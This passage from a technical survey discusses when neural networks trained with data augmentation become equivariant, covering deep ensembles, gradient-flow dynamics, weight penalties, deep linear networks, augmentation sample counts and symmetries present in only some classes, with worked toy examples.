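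Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, had already proved the result for infinitely wide networks. In this limit, a fully connected network has a fixed kernel, and the similarity it assigns to two inputs doesn't change when the same group element g transforms both. Comparing gx with the training inputs is therefore the same as comparing x with the training inputs transformed by g⁻¹. With full augmentation, the transformed training inputs are the original ones in a different order, so on an invariant task the average prediction across networks is the same for x and gx. Individual networks still vary around this average, so infinite width alone does not make a single network equivariant.

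The theorem's proof works with any latent actions that meet the conditions, so the theorem does not identify a latent action in the individual networks. In a fully connected network, these actions can even leave every hidden neuron unchanged, as in the one-weight network.

But the ensemble as a whole, viewed as one wide network, would have a permutation action if it contained the transformed copies of each of its members. Transforming the input would then swap the features of these copies. For example, placing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) side by side gives the two hidden neurons of the original |x| network, and negating x swaps them.

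### How close finite ensembles come

Gerken and Kessel tested their result on a simple model of a magnet, a 5 × 5 grid of spins that each point up or down. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn does not change its energy. They trained up to 10,000 fully connected networks to predict the energy of grids in all four orientations. On random inputs unlike the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied between orientations by 82% of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

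They also trained convolutional networks on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many orientations of a digit, on average, received the same label as the upright one.

| Method | 4 orientations | 8 orientations | 16 orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network with augmentation | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
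| Symmetry built in | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The networks with built-in symmetry don't score perfectly for 8 and 16 orientations because turning an image by less than 90 degrees requires interpolating between pixels. Averaging 100 networks works about as well as building in the symmetry, but getting closer to exact equivariance this way may take many more networks. Gerken and Kessel's bound implies that halving the deviation from the ideal average may take four times as many.

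Nordenfors and Flinth tested the condition on the architecture by training ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits. On unfamiliar photographs, the ensemble with symmetric filter shapes gave the same label to an average of 3.89 of each photograph's four orientations, compared with 3.66 for the ensemble with asymmetric shapes. The difference was much larger in the predicted probabilities, which diverged between orientations by about 0.03 with symmetric shapes and 0.5 with asymmetric ones.

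Even the ensembles that started from an asymmetric distribution of weights became more equivariant during training. The theorem does not explain this, because it only shows that a symmetric distribution stays symmetric. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that training may also make asymmetric distributions more symmetric.

A method that needs less compute is to average the weights from successive steps at the end of one training run, which gives a single network. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) models the end of training as random motion around a minimum. It shows that, for very wide networks, this averaging improves equivariance more than its effect on the loss alone would suggest. Experiments with seven models on five image datasets support the prediction. But this averaging only removes noise around the solution the run reached.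 In the one-weight example, w would stay close to 1 at the end of a run, so averaging its values would still give ReLU(x).

### A single network that starts out equivariant

The strongest results for single networks apply when the layers are equivariant at the start of training. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) fixes a latent action for each layer and considers the set of all weights A that make every layer equivariant under its action, that is, those with gA = A.

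The augmented loss is the same at A and gA. Where gA = A, the gradient of the loss must therefore also be symmetric, so it points along the equivariant set instead of out of it. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, therefore never leaves the set if it starts there. Within the set, augmentation and built-in symmetry lead to the same training path and the same stationary points, where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes a condition on the architecture, similar to the one for ensembles, and another on how the architecture's parameters describe the weights.

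However, a stationary point can be stable when the symmetry is built in and unstable under augmentation. This happens in the one-weight network if we replace ReLU with the smooth function GELU. With no action on the hidden neuron, the equivariant set contains only w = 0, so a network with built-in symmetry cannot leave that point. Under augmentation, the slope of the loss at w = 0 is zero by symmetry, but the loss is lower on both sides, so the slightest disturbance moves w towards one of two solutions that are not invariant. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that an equivariant point that is strictly stable under augmentation is also stable when the symmetry is built in.

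One experiment started with small convolutional networks trained with built-in invariance to quarter turns, then removed the constraint and continued training on randomly rotated digits. With symmetric filter shapes and a suitable parameterisation, the weights drifted from the equivariant set by only about 10⁻⁷ over 50 updates on the whole training set. The drift was about 5 × 10⁻³ over 50 updates on random batches of 100 images, and much greater with batches of one image. A small batch contains only a few random rotations, so its gradient is not exactly symmetric.

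A penalty can turn the equivariant set into an attractor. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, split the weights into an equivariant part X and a remainder Y, and add (γ/2)‖Y‖² to the loss. Near the equivariant set, Y then changes at the rate

dY/dt ≈ −(H + γ)Y,

where H is the curvature of the augmented loss in the directions that leave the set. If H is negative, Y grows without the penalty, but a large enough γ makes it shrink exponentially. Under some assumptions about the loss, they prove that for any starting distance, some γ is large enough to bring the weights back to the set.

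They tested four values of γ on networks that started near the equivariant set. With γ = 1, the networks trained on augmented digits stayed close to that set, while those trained on upright digits drifted considerably. With γ = 0.0001, the networks trained on augmented digits drifted too. Ordinary weight decay shrinks both X and Y, and it is often about as weak as the smallest of these penalties.

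The penalty requires choosing a latent action in advance, and a poor choice can ruin the network. In the one-weight example, a strong penalty would hold w at zero, which makes the output invariant but useless.

### When the lowest loss forces equivariance

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which almost certainly lie outside the equivariant set. We can study where training could end without following its whole path. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the simplest such argument, for networks that learn a probability distribution over weights. If the symmetric loss has a unique minimum, that minimum must lie in the equivariant set, because otherwise the group would map it to a second minimum.

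Neural networks rarely have a unique minimum in their weights, since reordering the neurons gives others, but the argument also works for functions. If a network class contains the transformed version of each of its functions, and only one function reaches the lowest loss on symmetric data, then that function must be equivariant, even if many weight settings compute it. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) reports equivariant outputs at the global minima of the two learning problems it considers. The argument doesn't apply to the one-weight network, because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) tie for the lowest loss.

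Training must also reach the lowest loss. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) show that deep linear networks have no local minima with a higher loss than the global minimum. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. A narrow layer can still make optimization difficult, because it limits the rank of the product W = W_L⋯W₁. They analyse this case for squared error and an output that should be invariant under a finite cyclic group.

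They find that augmentation and built-in invariance give the same critical points in terms of the product W. All except the global optimum are saddles, from which the loss can decrease further. Every critical point is also invariant, so a network trained with full augmentation cannot settle on a non-invariant function.

A simple case is a linear network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a symmetry that swaps them. The network learns from the average products of input and target values. With augmentation, the target has the same average product with x₁ as with x₂, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two inputs. Limiting the rank restricts which of the remaining directions the network can use, and all of these directions are invariant.

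An invariance penalty adds critical points, but these are also saddles, except for the global optimum. As the penalty gets stronger, this optimum moves continuously towards the solution with built-in invariance.

In a linear network, we can sometimes infer that the hidden features are invariant from the invariance of the whole function. Suppose W = W₂W₁ is invariant, so W₂W₁ρ(g) = W₂W₁. If W₂ maps different features to different outputs, we can cancel it and get W₁ρ(g) = W₁, so the hidden features are invariant. If W₂ discards some directions, W₁ may contain arbitrary non-invariant weights in those directions, just as a neuron with no effect on the output may have arbitrary incoming weights.

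None of this carries over to ReLU networks in general. The one-weight network has two minima under full augmentation, and neither is invariant.

### One symmetry, many equivariant sets

The distance to an equivariant set also depends on which latent action defines the set. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, point out that a network has many such sets, one for each way the group can act on the hidden neurons. They studied networks whose task is symmetric under reordering three inputs. At the core of their example are three hidden neurons, which compute

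ReLU(ax₁ + b(x₂ + x₃)), ReLU(ax₂ + b(x₁ + x₃)) and ReLU(ax₃ + b(x₁ + x₂)).

Reordering the inputs reorders the neurons in the same way. A second network of the same form, with fixed weights, supplied the correct outputs.

If a = b, all three neurons have the same weights and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical. Training with built-in symmetry therefore cannot cross the line a = b. If the correct weights lie on the other side, the network gets stuck in a poor minimum.

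Xie and Smidt then removed the constraint at such a minimum and continued training. The loss fell, while the equivariance error rose and then returned to zero. The final weights were the correct ones with the neurons in a different order. Each neuron now had a different special input, so reordering the inputs still permuted the neurons, but by a different permutation. Someone who measured the distance to the original equivariant set would have wrongly concluded that the network had lost its layerwise equivariance.

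This is a rare case where an unconstrained nonlinear network has been shown to reach equivariant layers. However, the task makes that outcome likely. The network that generated the target outputs had equivariant layers and the same number of neurons as the trained network. If the weights are identifiable, a trained network that matches it exactly should therefore differ only in the order of its neurons. Training also started from an equivariant minimum instead of random weights. Xie and Smidt do not know in general when removing the constraint lets a network escape such a minimum.

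### How many transformations augmentation needs

Full augmentation is impossible for a continuous group and impractical for a large finite one. Approximate invariance can still be cheap. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, analyse classical estimators that choose from an r-dimensional space of functions, of which an r_inv-dimensional subspace is invariant. With n examples and a random set of |S| transformations, the expected squared error is of the order

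r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

Without augmentation it would be about r/n. The second term becomes unimportant once |S| exceeds about r/r_inv. For example, if one tenth of the dimensions are invariant, about ten random transformations give nearly the full benefit, however large the group is.

Exact invariance requires averaging over many more group elements than approximate invariance does. Tahmasebi and colleagues use Fourier analysis on the group to split each function into components, with one type for each irreducible representation. Averaging over the whole group removes every non-invariant component, while averaging over a random subset only shrinks them. If the function space contains every type, equal-weight averaging over any smaller set than the whole group fails to remove all the non-invariant components.

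*The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) finds a similar gap for least-squares fits augmented with random rotations. With T rotations, the symmetry error falls roughly as 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rotations. Both results concern methods much simpler than neural networks, but they make it plausible that augmentation can give a network nearly all the accuracy available from a symmetry and still leave a measurable equivariance error.

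### A symmetry that appears in only some classes

The results so far mostly assume that the group transforms every training example. In practice, some kinds of object may appear in every orientation and others in only a few. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, by Andrea Perin and Stéphane Deny, examines whether networks extend the symmetry from the first kind to the second.

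Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on handwritten digits in eight orientations. They left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5, and kept every orientation of the other nine. All three networks classified new images in the familiar orientations well but did considerably worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not lead to grokking, but using more closely spaced orientations improved accuracy on the missing digits.

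Their explanation uses the kernel of an infinitely wide network. Suppose the training set contains several orientations of two objects, A with the label 1 and B with the label −1. Arrange them alternately around a ring, and suppose the similarity of two images depends only on their distance along the ring. The similarity matrix K is then circulant. If one image is missing, the error in its predicted label is

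(1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ over all eigenvalues of K),

where λ_alt is the eigenvalue for the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, …). An error below 1 leaves the predicted label with the correct sign.

The formula follows from the standard result that the error for a left-out example i is (K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y lists the labels. Since K is circulant, K⁻¹ multiplies the alternating labels by 1/λ_alt, and each diagonal entry of K⁻¹ equals the average of K's inverse eigenvalues.

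With two orientations of each object, we can reuse the four-position matrix with first row (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5). Each image has similarity 0.5 to both images of the other object but only 0.2 to the other image of its own object. The eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the last belongs to the alternating pattern. The error is 5/1.99, or about 2.5, so the predicted label for a missing image of A is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which has the sign of B's label. If we swap the similarities 0.5 and 0.2, the error falls to 0.67 and the prediction becomes 0.33, which has the correct sign.

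The kernel method therefore succeeds when the missing image is similar enough to other images of the same object. It does not learn from B that rotation preserves labels. Adding intermediate orientations helps because it gives the missing image closer neighbours with the same label.

For real digits the similarity matrix is not exactly circulant, so Perin and Deny averaged its entries along the diagonals. They had no prior justification for this step, but the resulting formula tracked the errors of the exact kernel method well and agreed qualitatively with those of a trained finite-width network. It worked poorly for a convolutional network whose final step averages its responses over the whole image.

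These failures do not contradict the ensemble theorem, because data with a missing orientation are not symmetric. They also do not rule out equivariant hidden layers. The features (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) swap when x is negated, but an output layer that uses only the first still gives different answers for x and −x. Similarly, a digit classifier could have equivariant early layers and fail only because its last layers never learned to treat the missing orientation of a 5 like the others. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that engineers have not built in. Their results support this for labelling unfamiliar orientations, but Perin and Deny did not test whether the hidden features were equivariant.

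### From random weights to equivariant layers

Adding neurons to the one-weight network shows how a single network can reach an equivariant function from a random start. Let

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + … + ReLU(w_mx),

and train it on the same two inputs from small random weights. The positive weights grow until they add up to 1, and the negative ones until they add up to −1. The network then computes |x| exactly. This fails only if all the weights start with the same sign, which for ten neurons has a probability of about 0.2%.

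Even here, the layer need not have a permutation action. For instance, three neurons could end with the weights 0.3, 0.7 and −1. A linear map can then exchange the features for 1 and −1, but no reordering and rescaling can, as in the earlier example of duplicate neurons.

The margin argument applies to group multiplication, and no comparable theory exists for deep ReLU networks trained on images. If training produced an exactly equivariant and identifiable network, the theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues would imply that its layers are equivariant too. But no one has proved that a single network reaches such a function from random weights, or bounded how far its layers can be from equivariance when the network is only approximately equivariant.

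Such a theory would also have to explain why an invariance loss made the layers of VGG11s so much closer to equivariant than augmentation alone did. Duan and Montúfar's analysis of invariance penalties covers only linear networks, and Nordenfors and Flinth analyse a penalty on the weights rather than the outputs.
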